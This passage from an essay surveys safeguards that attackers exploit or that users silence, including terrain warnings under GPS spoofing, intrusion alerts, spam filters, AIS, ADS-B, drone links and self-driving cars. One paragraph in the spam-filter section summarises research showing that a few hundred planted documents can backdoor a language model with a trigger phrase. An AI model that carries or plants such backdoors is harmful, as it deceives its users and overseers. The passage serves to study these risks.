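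Part of manufacturers' work is still measuring the problem. *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-phase plan that includes a monitor to log each aircraft's symptoms and where they occurred. The European Space Agency is developing JASPER, which would recognise suspicious signals and warn the crew, according to Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026). In November 2026, *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded that the FAA needed to do more against such attacks.

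### Accidents with the warning off

OPSGROUP knew of no accident caused by spoofing when it reported in 2024. An air ambulance crash in New Mexico on 14 May 2026 has since drawn attention to GPS interference, but it is weak evidence about silenced warnings. The US military was jamming GPS in the area that night, and the pilots told a controller they had lost GPS. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), the military stopped jamming at the controllers' request, then resumed after the crew said they could see their destination and would land visually. Five minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain, killing all four people aboard.

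The preliminary report gives no cause and doesn't mention a terrain warning. The U.S. Department of the Interior's safety bulletin *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) treats jamming as a possible factor in the crew's loss of navigation. A retired airline pilot told ABC News that losing GPS should not cause a crew to lose their aircraft and that there had to be more to the crash (*Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, 2026).

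Earlier crashes show the danger of silencing terrain warnings more clearly, though no adversary was involved. In October 2016 a small airliner hit a mountain near Togiak, Alaska, killing three people. The operator's pilots often flew low enough in good visibility to set off warnings, and the company let them routinely switch the warnings off. Investigators listed this practice, and poor guidance on when to turn the warnings back on, among the factors in the accident. In 2012 the captain of a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia switched off a genuine terrain warning because he thought the map was wrong. The aircraft hit Mount Salak, killing all 45 people aboard.

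Both crews had a reason to doubt the warning, and on most flights they would have been right. Spoofing gives many more crews the same reason. OPSGROUP suggests that pilots take about five seconds to judge a warning instead of climbing by reflex. This would prevent some dangerous climbs at cruising height, but the delay could matter a great deal to a crew that really is flying towards a mountain.

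### Floods of intrusion alerts

Computer intruders can set off alarms on purpose. An intrusion detector such as Snort, a widely used free program, compares network traffic with a list of patterns typical of attacks. In 2001 a program called Stick used Snort's own list to send harmless packets that matched the patterns. Patton, Yurcik and Doss described the same weakness that year in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*. An attacker could hide a real intrusion among thousands of false alerts, or keep sending packets until the staff stopped checking the alerts.

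Snort's developers added an option to ignore packets that did not belong to a real connection between two computers, such as the fake ones. An attacker could still raise false alerts by opening real connections, but that took more work and made forging the sender's address much harder.

Intrusion detectors produce too many false alerts even when nobody provokes them, because attacks are a tiny share of traffic. Stefan Axelsson worked through the arithmetic in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Suppose a network produces a million records a day, 20 of which belong to attacks. A detector that catches all 20 but wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000 will raise about 1,000 false alerts, so only about 2 per cent of its alerts will be real. For two thirds of its alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag only one harmless record in 100,000.

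It is difficult to tell whether an attacker has worn staff down with false alerts. In 2013 thieves stole 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that a detection system raised alerts in time, but that staff did not act on them and had turned off a feature that could have deleted the thieves' software automatically. The magazine gave no indication that the thieves had provoked earlier false alerts.

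In 2022, an attacker broke into Uber by wearing down a contractor. The attacker had the contractor's password, but each login attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one. The requests were real warnings rather than false alarms, but repetition made them feel like a nuisance. In 2023, Microsoft strengthened its version of this check by making users type a number from the login screen into their phone. A user who isn't trying to log in has no number to type, so an attacker can no longer get in just because a tired user taps "approve".

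### Poisoned spam filters

An attacker can also corrupt an alarm that learns from experience. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested this on SpamBayes, a filter that learned how often each word appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. Their attack messages contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter's owner would correctly label these messages as spam, and the filter would then learn to treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

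The best practical version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail when the attacker controlled 1 per cent of the training mail, about 100 messages in 10,000. The researchers judged that most users would then gain nothing by keeping the filter, and an owner who stopped using it would see all the spammer's advertisements again. They did not test this on real users, who might have retrained the filter or switched to another one.

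A second attack blocked a particular message. A dishonest contractor, for instance, could send a company spam full of the words he expected in a rival's bid, so that the filter would hide the bid. If he guessed 30 per cent of the words correctly, the attack worked about 60 per cent of the time.

The researchers also tried a defence that measured how each new message would change the filter's accuracy, and excluded from training any message that would reduce it. This defence rejected every message from the first attack and no ordinary mail. It could not reliably stop the second attack, because the harm appeared only when the rival's bid arrived.

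SpamBayes is now of historical interest, and large mail providers train their filters on far more mail than one attacker can send. Attackers have still tried to mislead these filters, usually to make them miss spam. Google's Elie Bursztein wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to skew Gmail's filter by reporting spam as legitimate.

Research on poisoned training data has since moved to language models. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared in the prompt. The number needed was roughly the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, the planted text was 0.00016 per cent of the training data, so keeping the share of bad data small does not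 guarantee safety. Attackers can also make language models refuse harmless requests without altering the training data.

### Fire alarms in schools

On 24 March 1998 an 11-year-old boy set off the fire alarm at his school near Jonesboro, Arkansas, so that pupils and teachers would evacuate as they had practised. He then joined a 13-year-old friend in the woods nearby, and the two boys shot at people leaving the building, killing four girls and a teacher and wounding ten others.

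Many American schools reconsidered their fire procedures only after the February 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida, which killed 17 people. A state commission found that the gunfire had triggered the fire alarm by accident, although early reports said the gunman had set it off to draw people out. The alarm still endangered people on the third floor, where six of the victims died, because many students had gone into the hallway thinking there was a fire.

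Some districts then told teachers to pause when an unannounced alarm sounded, look for signs of fire or violence, and wait for instructions. Pausing would have helped at Jonesboro only if someone had noticed the boys in the woods. The policy responded to a real danger at Parkland, but the alarm there was not a trick.

Fire-safety officials objected that a corridor can fill with smoke while a class waits, and that pupils who learn to doubt the alarm may be slow to leave in a real fire. They often cite the 1958 fire at Our Lady of the Angels school in Chicago, which killed 92 pupils and three nuns after a late alarm. American schools still have thousands of fires a year, and attackers have rarely used alarms as a lure, so routine delay would affect many more real fires than ambushes. Very few of these fires are fatal, which may be partly because pupils evacuate promptly.

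The National Fire Protection Association's fire alarm code allows a limited pause before the general alarm sounds. When a smoke detector goes off, trained staff have 15 seconds to acknowledge it and up to three minutes to investigate. The pause ends automatically, and if a second detector goes off, the general alarm sounds at once. The pause doesn't apply when someone pulls an alarm handle, so it would not stop an attacker from emptying a school that way.

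### Alarm fatigue and the people who pay for silence

People can stop responding to an alarm without switching it off. Psychologists and hospital researchers call this alarm fatigue. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If people did the same with an alarm that is right one time in five, they would ignore four fifths of the real dangers. The villagers in the wolf fable, who lost ten times as much from an attack as from a response, would have done better to answer every such alarm.

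Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million monitor alarms in 31 days from 77 intensive-care beds. They checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89 per cent were false. At Boston Medical Center, staff on a heart ward kept the alarms on but changed the monitors' settings so that they sounded only when someone needed to act. Whalen and colleagues (2014) reported 89 per cent fewer audible alarms and no resulting harm to patients.

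False alarms do not always cause fatigue. Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied collision warnings at five American air traffic control centres. Nearly half were false, but controllers were no slower to respond where false warnings were more common. They could see the aircraft on their screens and had often spotted the conflict before the warning sounded. A pilot in cloud cannot check a terrain warning by looking out of the window, which makes fatigue more likely and a second source of position data more valuable.

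The person who silences an alarm is often not the person it protects.

| Alarm | What false alarms cost its keeper | Who suffers if it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain warning | Distraction and needless climbs | Crew and passengers |
| Intrusion alerts | Analysts' time | The company and its customers |
| Spam filter | Lost mail | Mostly the user |
| School fire alarm | Disruption and possible exposure to a gunman | Pupils and staff |
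| Hospital monitor | Interrupted work | The patient |

Pilots have the strongest reason to be careful, because they would die in the crash along with their passengers. Some switch the warning off anyway, so indifference to other people cannot be the whole explanation. False warnings distract them on every affected flight, while most pilots will never need a real one. Making the people who run an alarm bear more of the harm might help in a company that ignores its intrusion alerts, but it would do little for pilots, who already risk their lives and still can't tell which warnings are real.

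## Safety signals that an enemy can read or jam

Ships and aircraft avoid collisions partly by broadcasting their positions. An enemy can receive the same broadcasts, so captains and commanders sometimes switch them off where they expect an attack. Attack drones depend on a radio link that lets a pilot see the target and steer. An enemy can jam that link with noise, and armies have responded with software that finishes the attack without it.

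### Ships that go dark

A moving ship's Automatic Identification System (AIS) transmits the ship's name, position, course and speed by radio every few seconds. Officers on other ships see these reports plotted on a screen, which helps them avoid collisions at night, in fog, or where a headland hides a vessel from radar. An international treaty requires AIS on passenger ships and on cargo ships of 300 gross tonnage or more that sail between countries. The reports are unencrypted so that the crew of any nearby ship can read them in time to turn. Anyone can buy a receiver, and websites combine reports from shore stations and satellites into a map of the world's shipping.

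The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in November 2023. They said they were targeting ships linked to Israel, and later also ships linked to the United States and Britain. To identify those ships, they could look up the names broadcast over AIS in ownership records. Some ships came under attack because outdated information still tied them to an Israeli company. *New MARAD Advisory Urges Ships to Disable AIS Tracking in Red Sea* (Schuler, 2026) reports more than 100 attacks by October 2025, when a ceasefire in Gaza brought a lull.

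The treaty allows captains to switch off AIS in some cases. A text that the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, adopted in 2026 requires ships to keep AIS on at all times, except where international rules protect navigational information. The agency's guidelines let a captain switch it off if he believes transmitting could endanger the ship. He should record the reason in the logbook and switch AIS back on as soon as the danger has passed.

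The US Maritime Administration (MARAD) advises American ships to use this exception in some places but not others. One warning, reproduced by the ship officers' union AMO in *MARAD Issues New Maritime Advisory for Red Sea Travel*, strongly advised ships to turn AIS off in the Red Sea and nearby waters unless the captain thought this would make the ship less safe. It recommended leaving AIS on in the Persian Gulf. In March 2026 MARAD repeated the advice for the Red Sea and, as Schuler reports, encouraged ships with AIS off to send regular position updates directly to the US Navy. The navy then knows where to send help, but a freighter on a collision course with one of these ships still gets no AIS warning.

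It is unclear how much turning AIS off protects a ship. The Houthis have attacked ships with AIS on and with it off. The insurer Skuld's *Updated threats to shipping in the Red Sea* calls the evidence mixed and adds that a ship with AIS off may be harder to help after an attack. Comparing attack rates would not settle the question, because the captains who turn AIS off are probably those with the most reason to expect an attack. MARAD's warning about false radio calls is better evidence that attackers value the signal. People posing as Yemeni authorities have told ships to turn AIS on, which would be pointless if they could find and identify ships just as easily without it.

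Most ships kept transmitting anyway. Lloyd's List Intelligence's *Red Sea Risk* found that only 6 to 9 per cent of weekly passages through the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, were made with AIS off in 2024. Many of the most worried owners had already sent their ships around Africa, so this figure covers only ships whose owners were willing to take the risk. Some crews used AIS to argue their innocence, typing messages such as "no link to Israel" into the field meant for the ship's destination. Fuentes (2024) points out in *Does manipulating AIS data help ships avoid Houthi attacks?* that counting signals alone would have been misleading, because a drop may mean that ships have left the area or are still there with the transmitter off.

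AIS gaps also became more common outside the Red Sea. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted six suspicious gaps on routes across the Indian Ocean in the first half of 2023, and 12 in January 2024 alone. These numbers are small, but the ships were sailing between southern Africa and India or Indonesia, mostly far from the Houthis.

A merchant ship may also be safer if a nervous navy can identify it. On 28 February 2026, during a crisis around the Strait of Hormuz, the European Union's naval information centre for the Indian Ocean, MSCIO (2026), advised ships there to keep AIS transmitting and to identify themselves clearly. A day later, MSCIO told them to follow company policy instead, which left the choice to the owners. The centre was weighing the risk that a navy would misidentify a silent ship against the risk that an attacker would use AIS to find a transmitting one. Both updates also advised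 ships to keep away from warships and to rely more on radar.

### The collision over Washington

Aircraft use a similar system called ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, altitude and speed about once a second, and ADS-B In shows pilots nearby aircraft. Since January 2020, American rules have required ADS-B Out at high altitude and near large airports, but not ADS-B In. Military aircraft may fly without broadcasting during "sensitive government missions", because the signal could show an enemy, for example, where a helicopter would take officials in an emergency.

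On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gave Congress the full analysis by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Homendy chairs. The helicopter's crew were on the pilot's yearly test of flying with night vision goggles. The military considered the flight path sensitive because of the routes and landing sites, so the helicopter did not have to broadcast its position by ADS-B Out.

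The crew apparently tried to broadcast anyway. About eight minutes before the collision, as they approached the busy airspace around the airport, they switched the transponder to a mode that should have started ADS-B Out. Army procedure forbade changing modes in flight. The brigade's commander said doing so would keep a pilot's eyes inside the cockpit for too long, but the helicopter's manual shows that it takes two button presses. Changing the mode did not start ADS-B Out because somebody had set up the transponder incorrectly, probably when the Army installed it in April 2023.

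The NTSB nevertheless concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident. Controllers could see the helicopter on radar, and ADS-B Out would hardly have changed the timing of the collision alert in the tower. The jet had no ADS-B In, so its pilots could not have received the helicopter's broadcast. An older system did warn them about 19 seconds before impact, but only with the words "traffic, traffic", and they had been trained not to turn or climb on that warning alone.

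Receivers might have helped the crews avoid the collision. In an NTSB simulation, ADS-B alerts would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds and again 35 seconds before the collision, and shown them where to look. In another, a traffic application on the helicopter pilots' tablets would have given an alert 48 seconds before. The tablets were probably strapped to the pilots' thighs, where neither was likely to look during a low flight at night, and they could not have heard an alarm over the noise. But the helicopter could have detected the jet without broadcasting anything, because the jet was transmitting. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) quotes Homendy's view that ADS-B In on both aircraft would have prevented the collision.

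NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) instead blames poor airspace design, oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. AVweb reports that the board said the main cause was a helicopter route close to a runway approach, with no procedure to keep the traffic apart. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet, over the river's eastern bank, would pass about 75 feet below a jet landing on that runway. Radar data from 2018 to early 2025 showed 348 occasions when aircraft and helicopters on the two routes involved came within 500 feet of each other.

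### A wartime exemption on a training flight

The missing broadcast did not cause the collision, but the investigation showed that the Army aviation brigade had applied a security exemption more broadly than the FAA required. Under the brigade's procedure, described in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (McKenny, 2026), crews were not to broadcast ADS-B Out on a mission and could not change modes in flight. If any part of a flight was sensitive, the aircraft therefore did not broadcast at all, even beside a busy airport. The FAA's exemption would have allowed a crew to stop broadcasting near a secret landing site and switch the broadcast on for the last ten miles.

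Leaving ADS-B Out off for long periods also hid a fault. Eight of the battalion's helicopters, including the one that crashed, had no recent record of transmitting it. The Army did not know because it had no regular check, and a crew that never expects to broadcast is unlikely to notice a broken transmitter. The exemption had come close to removing the safeguard, since even a crew that wanted to broadcast could not.

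The investigation did not identify any enemy that had used this battalion's broadcasts. The danger was real in principle, because anyone with a receiver can follow an aircraft and work out where it regularly lands. But the Army guarded against this possibility by habit instead of judging each flight. The exemption could be reasonable for a secret evacuation rehearsal but not for a pilot's annual test, since both carry the same risk of collision near the airport but being tracked would do more harm on the rehearsal.

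In 2017, the American destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain collided with merchant ships two months apart, and 17 sailors died. Neither destroyer was broadcasting on AIS, because Navy warships usually didn't, for security. Investigators mainly blamed poor seamanship and training, but the Navy's chief, Admiral John Richardson, told senators that the Navy had taken secrecy too far and that its warships would now transmit in crowded waters. An enemy learns little from a destroyer's broadcast in one of the world's busiest straits, because hundreds of people on passing ships can already see the destroyer.

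Congress has tried to write that distinction into law for aircraft. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act unanimously in December 2025, and the House passed its own ALERT Act in April 2026. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reported in November that negotiators had agreed on terms for civilian aircraft but not military ones. The full agreement they announced on 7 December would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on every aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out, including military aircraft, according to Walsh (2026) in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*.

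Under the agreement, special missions would still be exempt, but routine flights, proficiency flights and flights that carry other federal officials would not. The pilot's test over Washington would have lost its exemption, at least if the Army had classed it by its purpose rather than its route. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), issued by the committee's Democrats, says that the military had exploited the old wording. It lists yearly reviews of the exceptions, audits of the FAA's oversight, and a report comparing use of the exemption before and after the change. Without that comparison, commanders could keep aircraft flying without broadcasting their position by calling more flights special. As of 7 December neither chamber had voted on the agreed text, which leaders expected to attach to a larger bill before the end of the year.

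### What jamming does to a drone

Most small attack drones in Ukraine carry a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot watches the video through goggles and steers by hand until the drone hits something. This takes two radio signals, one for commands to the drone and one for video back to the pilot. A stronger signal from a nearby transmitter on the same frequency stops the drone from receiving commands, and interference that blocks the video leaves the pilot unable to steer.

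Both signals are weakest as the drone dives towards a vehicle or a trench. The drone is then farthest from its pilot, hills and buildings may block the signals, and it is closest to the defender's jammer, which soldiers often mount on the vehicle itself. A drone that has flown ten kilometres without trouble may therefore lose contact with its pilot in the last few hundred metres, and drift past the target or crash.

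Armies adopted the radio link to steer drones, but it also works as a safeguard because it lets a person watch the target until the last second and turn the drone away. In May 2023, a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender, and the pilot held off and guided him to Ukrainian lines. A defender who jams the link normally wants only to survive, and jamming helps because a remotely piloted drone can't operate without its pilot. The attacker can remove that advantage by making the drone depend less on its pilot.

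### Software for the last stretch

Terminal guidance steers a drone through the end of its flight without radio or satellite navigation. While the radio link still works, the pilot picks out a target on the screen and confirms it. The software stores what that patch of the picture looks like, finds it in each new frame, and steers to keep it in the centre. Once the drone has locked on, jamming radio or satellite signals has no effect. The guidance can still fail if the target drives behind a tree, smoke hides it, or the software confuses it with something similar.

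Reported hit rates with this software are much higher, although no published trial has compared the two kinds of drone under the same conditions.

| Who reported it | Steered by hand | With terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| An official at Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology programme, to Reuters (July 2024) | 30–50%, about 10% for new pilots | about 80%, as a forecast |
| Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, London (February 2025) | 20–40% reach the target | not given |
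| Kateryna Bondar, Center for Strategic and International Studies, Washington (March 2025) | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew with a drone team in Ukraine (June 2025) | 43% of flights | not given |

Jajcay's figure comes from his own team's record, and falls to between 20 and 30 per cent if it includes missions the team called off. Bondar's higher figures rest largely on what soldiers, officials and developers told her, and developers have a reason to report high hit rates. Commanders may also have given the new drones to their best pilots. Drones also failed for reasons other than jamming, such as bad weather, faulty parts and charges that did not explode. Still, the gap in Bondar's figures is wide enough that it would remain even if the higher figures were considerably exaggerated. An army needs five to ten drones for each hit on average at a hit rate of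 10 to 20 per cent, but fewer than two at 70 to 80 per cent.

Both armies have since changed their drones and jammers many times, so these rates may no longer hold. Accounts from 2026 agree that the software helps drones keep working under jamming. In June, Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) ("Jamming forces AI drones into being in Ukraine") reported that people still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch. In August, 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) ("Even though the Russians jam communications") cited an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment who said that drones could complete an attack after jamming had cut them off from the operator. In September, УНН's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026) ("Without GPS or a constant link") described AI that also helps drones and missiles navigate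 and correct their route under jamming.

Defenders are adapting in turn. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) ("It is no longer possible to stop the development"), published in October, explains why jamming may be losing its effect and considers whether dummy targets can fool the software instead. An army that can no longer break the link has a stronger reason to try to fool the software. A dummy tank is a lawful way to do this, but disguising a military vehicle as a civilian one would be another way.

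### Locking on and choosing

A drone that follows a target its pilot has picked is different from one that picks its own. For the second kind, people set an area and a type of target before launch. The software then searches the area, classifies something as that type of target, and attacks it without human approval. Neither side's public accounts show how often this happens.

| Kind of drone | Who picks the target | What jamming does | Last chance for a person to stop it |
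|---|---|---|---|
| Steered by hand over radio | Pilot | Usually makes it miss | Just before impact, if the link holds |
| Terminal guidance | Pilot, before lock-on | Little after lock-on | When the link fails |
| Unaided selection | Software, within preset limits | Little | Launch, if there is no link |
| Steered through a cable | Pilot | Nothing | Just before impact, if the cable holds |

AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), a journalist's account based on time with Ukrainian drone units, found that human operators still authorised strikes. It also cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on electronic warfare, who reported that Russia was using exploding drones that found and struck targets with no operator. Investigators can examine a wrecked drone to see whether it carried a computer and software able to do this, but it is harder for them to tell whether the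 drone or a person chose its last target. A year later, Valle still described Ukrainian drones as manually flown, and thought full autonomy was technically possible but that an army was unlikely to want it.

Even the simpler software can't tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. A Ukrainian soldier who praised the guidance told AI Frontiers that it "locks onto a target regardless of whether it's a civilian vehicle or not". The software's job is only to follow the target, so this is not a defect as long as the pilot has properly checked the target first. But it becomes a defect if anyone treats a successful lock as confirmation that the target is military.

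Human operators can also become less cautious about what they attack. Russian soldiers have attacked in civilian vehicles and clothes, according to AI Frontiers, and Ukraine has responded by training drone pilots to treat fairly ambiguous targets as threats. A human still makes the decision, but a driver in an ordinary car is less safe than before. Even a perfect radio link would not help, because the problem is caused by soldiers posing as civilians.

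### Whether jamming removes the human or moves the decision

With terminal guidance, a person still decides whom to attack but has to decide earlier. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds and a kilometre in 36. If jamming cuts the link at lock-on, nobody can call off the attack during that time. In most cases nothing important will change in 18 seconds, but sometimes a child will run up to the vehicle or the soldier beside it will raise his hands, and the pilot won't see it because the video feed is gone.

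Armies have long accepted such delays. A gunner can't call back a shell, and a shell fired at a target 20 kilometres away is in the air for longer than most drones fly after lock-on. A guided drone with a camera may spare more bystanders than artillery does, because the pilot has at least seen the target shortly before the strike. But the pilot may be unable to call off the strike after lock-on, as they could with a drone under full control. Defenders of the technology tend to compare it with artillery, while critics tend to compare it with fully controlled drones, and both comparisons are fair.

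The further back the decision moves, the more is lost. At 18 seconds, the pilot judges a particular vehicle that he can see. If software chooses the target an hour after launch, the last person involved has judged only that anything of a certain kind in a certain area may be attacked, and that judgement can be wrong for every vehicle the drone meets. The two designs use much of the same hardware, so an army can switch between them with a software update.

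Jamming is only one of several reasons armies want this change. According to Bondar, whom AI Frontiers cites, Ukraine needs to conserve a limited number of soldiers and get around human fatigue and stress. Skilled pilots are scarce, and if new ones hit with only one drone in ten, software that handles the hardest seconds of the flight is useful even without jamming. On Bondar's figures, guidance would cut the cost of each hit even if it doubled the price of a drone. Armies also want speed, and Ukraine says its Avengers system can identify a target in 2.2 seconds. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* frames the matter more broadly, as one of balancing survival, autonomy and ethics.

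Jamming best explains terminal guidance in its present form, because the software takes over at the point where the link tends to fail. The shortage of people and the wish for speed better explain letting drones select targets without human help. A drone doesn't need to choose its own target to survive the last 500 metres, but it does if one person is to send out fifty drones at once.

### Keeping the link

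A drone can avoid jamming and still have a human pilot. Since 2024 both sides have flown large numbers of drones that trail a hair-thin optical fibre from a spool. Commands and video travel through the fibre, so radio jammers can't block them. The video stays clear down to the ground, where radio video often breaks up, and the enemy can't find the drone or its pilot by tracking radio signals.

The cable also has drawbacks. The spool adds weight, which leaves less capacity for explosives, and a drone trailing ten or twenty kilometres of fibre is slower and clumsier. The fibre can snag on branches or snap, and threads lying across a field can lead the enemy back to the launch site. A pilot can still fly only one drone at a time.

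Both armies have kept developing autonomy as well as fibre-optic cables. If jamming were the only reason for autonomy, interest in it should have faded once the cables worked, so the armies may want it for other reasons too. This evidence is only partial, because fibre doesn't suit long distances or dense woods, and jamming therefore remains a problem for many flights.

Armies can also make radio links harder to jam. Drones can hop between frequencies, use bands that the enemy's jammers don't cover, or receive their signal from a second drone flying high overhead. None of these works indefinitely, since the enemy can build jammers that cover more frequencies. An army can also decide in advance what a drone should do if it loses contact before lock-on. The drone can climb to recover the signal, fly home, or land in an empty field, though each of these fallbacks wastes some drones. It can also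 be set to search for a target on its own, which is the only one of these options that can kill someone no pilot has seen.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear weapons raised the same problem. Only the president could order the use of American ones, so officials in the 1950s feared that a Soviet first strike might kill him or cut his communications, leaving the forces intact but unable to act. President Dwight Eisenhower therefore authorised certain senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or no means to reach him. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander who faced a large Russian attack and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Declassified papers show that the arrangement still existed under President Johnson.

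The Soviet Union's answer was a partly automatic system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Former Soviet officers have said that leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system, argued that it made war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation did not need to fire at the first uncertain warning. His argument deserves weight, but the system also left the decision dependent on sensors and on officers whom nobody could overrule. Both governments gave up some control because they expected that an enemy might cut the link to their leaders, although none had. They did so in peacetime, when they had years to consider other ways of protecting the link.

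## Self-driving cars that always give way

Engineers usually program self-driving cars to brake for people, whoever has the right of way, so anyone can stop one just by standing in front of it. This protects pedestrians, but it also lets pedestrians and other drivers ignore the car's right of way at little risk.

### Crosswalk chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies the game to a pedestrian and a car that reach a crossing at the same time. The version below uses invented numbers, measured in seconds lost.

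| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | Both lose 5 | Pedestrian loses 5, car loses 0 |
| Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian loses 0, car loses 5 | Both lose 1,000,000 |

A pedestrian and a driver each want to go first, but only if the other gives way. In Millard-Ball's model, the pedestrian gives way to a human driver, who might be drunk or distracted. According to UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time, a self-driving car is neither and obeys the law, so the pedestrian can step out expecting it to give way.

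Let p be the chance that the car fails to stop. If being hit counts as a loss of 1,000,000 seconds, a pedestrian who steps out loses 1,000,000p seconds on average, while one who waits loses 5. Stepping out is therefore the better choice when p is below 1 in 200,000. The pedestrian waits for a human driver who fails to stop one time in 10,000, because the average loss from stepping out would be 100 seconds, but steps out in front of a self-driving car that fails one time in a million, where the average loss is one second.

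One pedestrian delays the car by only five seconds, but a crowd can hold it almost indefinitely. If people arrive at random at a rate of λ per second and the car needs a gap of g seconds, its average wait is

(e^(λg) − 1)/λ − g.

A car that needs a five-second gap before it moves waits about 5 seconds on average if someone arrives every four seconds, 17 seconds if someone arrives every two, and well over two minutes if someone arrives every second. A human driver would edge forward well before two minutes had passed.

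Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could act with impunity, and that slow journeys might discourage people from adopting self-driving cars in cities. He also thought streets might come to favour people on foot, which he saw as a benefit. At many crossings the law already gives pedestrians priority, but human drivers take it from them by looking as if they won't stop. Pedestrians exploit a self-driving car when they step out against the lights or block it on purpose, but not when they claim the priority the law gives them.

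The model assumes that people can tell which cars are driverless. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) likewise predicts that pedestrians will hesitate if they think a human is driving and cross boldly if they think a computer is. Volvo said in 2016 that it would leave its self-driving test cars in London unmarked, so that other drivers would not bully them. Robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, are easy to recognise by the large sensors on their roofs.

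### How small a threat could be

Charles Fox, a roboticist at the University of Lincoln, and his colleagues proposed in 2018 that a car could avoid this problem by sometimes refusing to give way. In their model, Sequential Chicken, a car and a pedestrian approach the same point over a series of turns. On each turn, each chooses to move one or two squares. Slowing to one square loses time, but if neither slows down, they collide and both receive a much larger penalty. The best strategy for each is to slow down with a probability that rises as they get closer but never reaches 100%. As soon as one slows and the other doesn't, the faster one goes first.

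The threat can be tiny in the single-turn game above, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour if each keeps going one time in 200,000. That would produce one collision in 40 billion encounters. But pedestrians can't tell such a car from one that always stops, so the threat would probably deter nobody. A company would also have to program its cars to keep going occasionally, whereas human drivers pose a threat simply because they make mistakes. Maclean's reports that Volvo and Google promised to accept liability for collisions involving their self-driving cars, which gives them a strong reason to avoid all contact with pedestrians.

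Fox's group therefore suggests a milder penalty. The car would come close enough to invade a person's space, which is unpleasant but harmless, so it could do this much more often than it could risk a crash. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested the model on 27 people, who each crossed 20 times in front of a small self-driving vehicle. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second, and the participants had to take very short steps to keep them slow too. When the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57 per cent of the time. People gave way more as they got closer, roughly as the model predicts, but they behaved as if a collision were no worse than a three-second delay.

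That low figure may reflect a dislike of near misses, or the participants' confidence that nothing would hurt them. An operator on board could cut the power at any time, and did so three times. The pedestrians in those cases said they were testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about real traffic, but those three people did exploit a safeguard because they trusted it.

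### Cones, blocked passengers and other abuse

Most pedestrians who meet a driverless car for the first time don't try to exploit it. In 2016, Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford hid a driver inside a car-seat costume and observed how 67 pedestrians and cyclists reacted to the apparently empty car. People generally dealt with it smoothly, except when it moved forward just as they were about to cross. However, people can't learn from a single encounter that the car always stops.

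Some drivers seem to look forward to taking advantage. The London School of Economics and the tyre maker Goodyear surveyed about 12,000 drivers in 11 countries in 2016 and found that more combative drivers were more open to sharing the road with self-driving cars. Their answers reflect expectations, as few of them can have encountered such a car.

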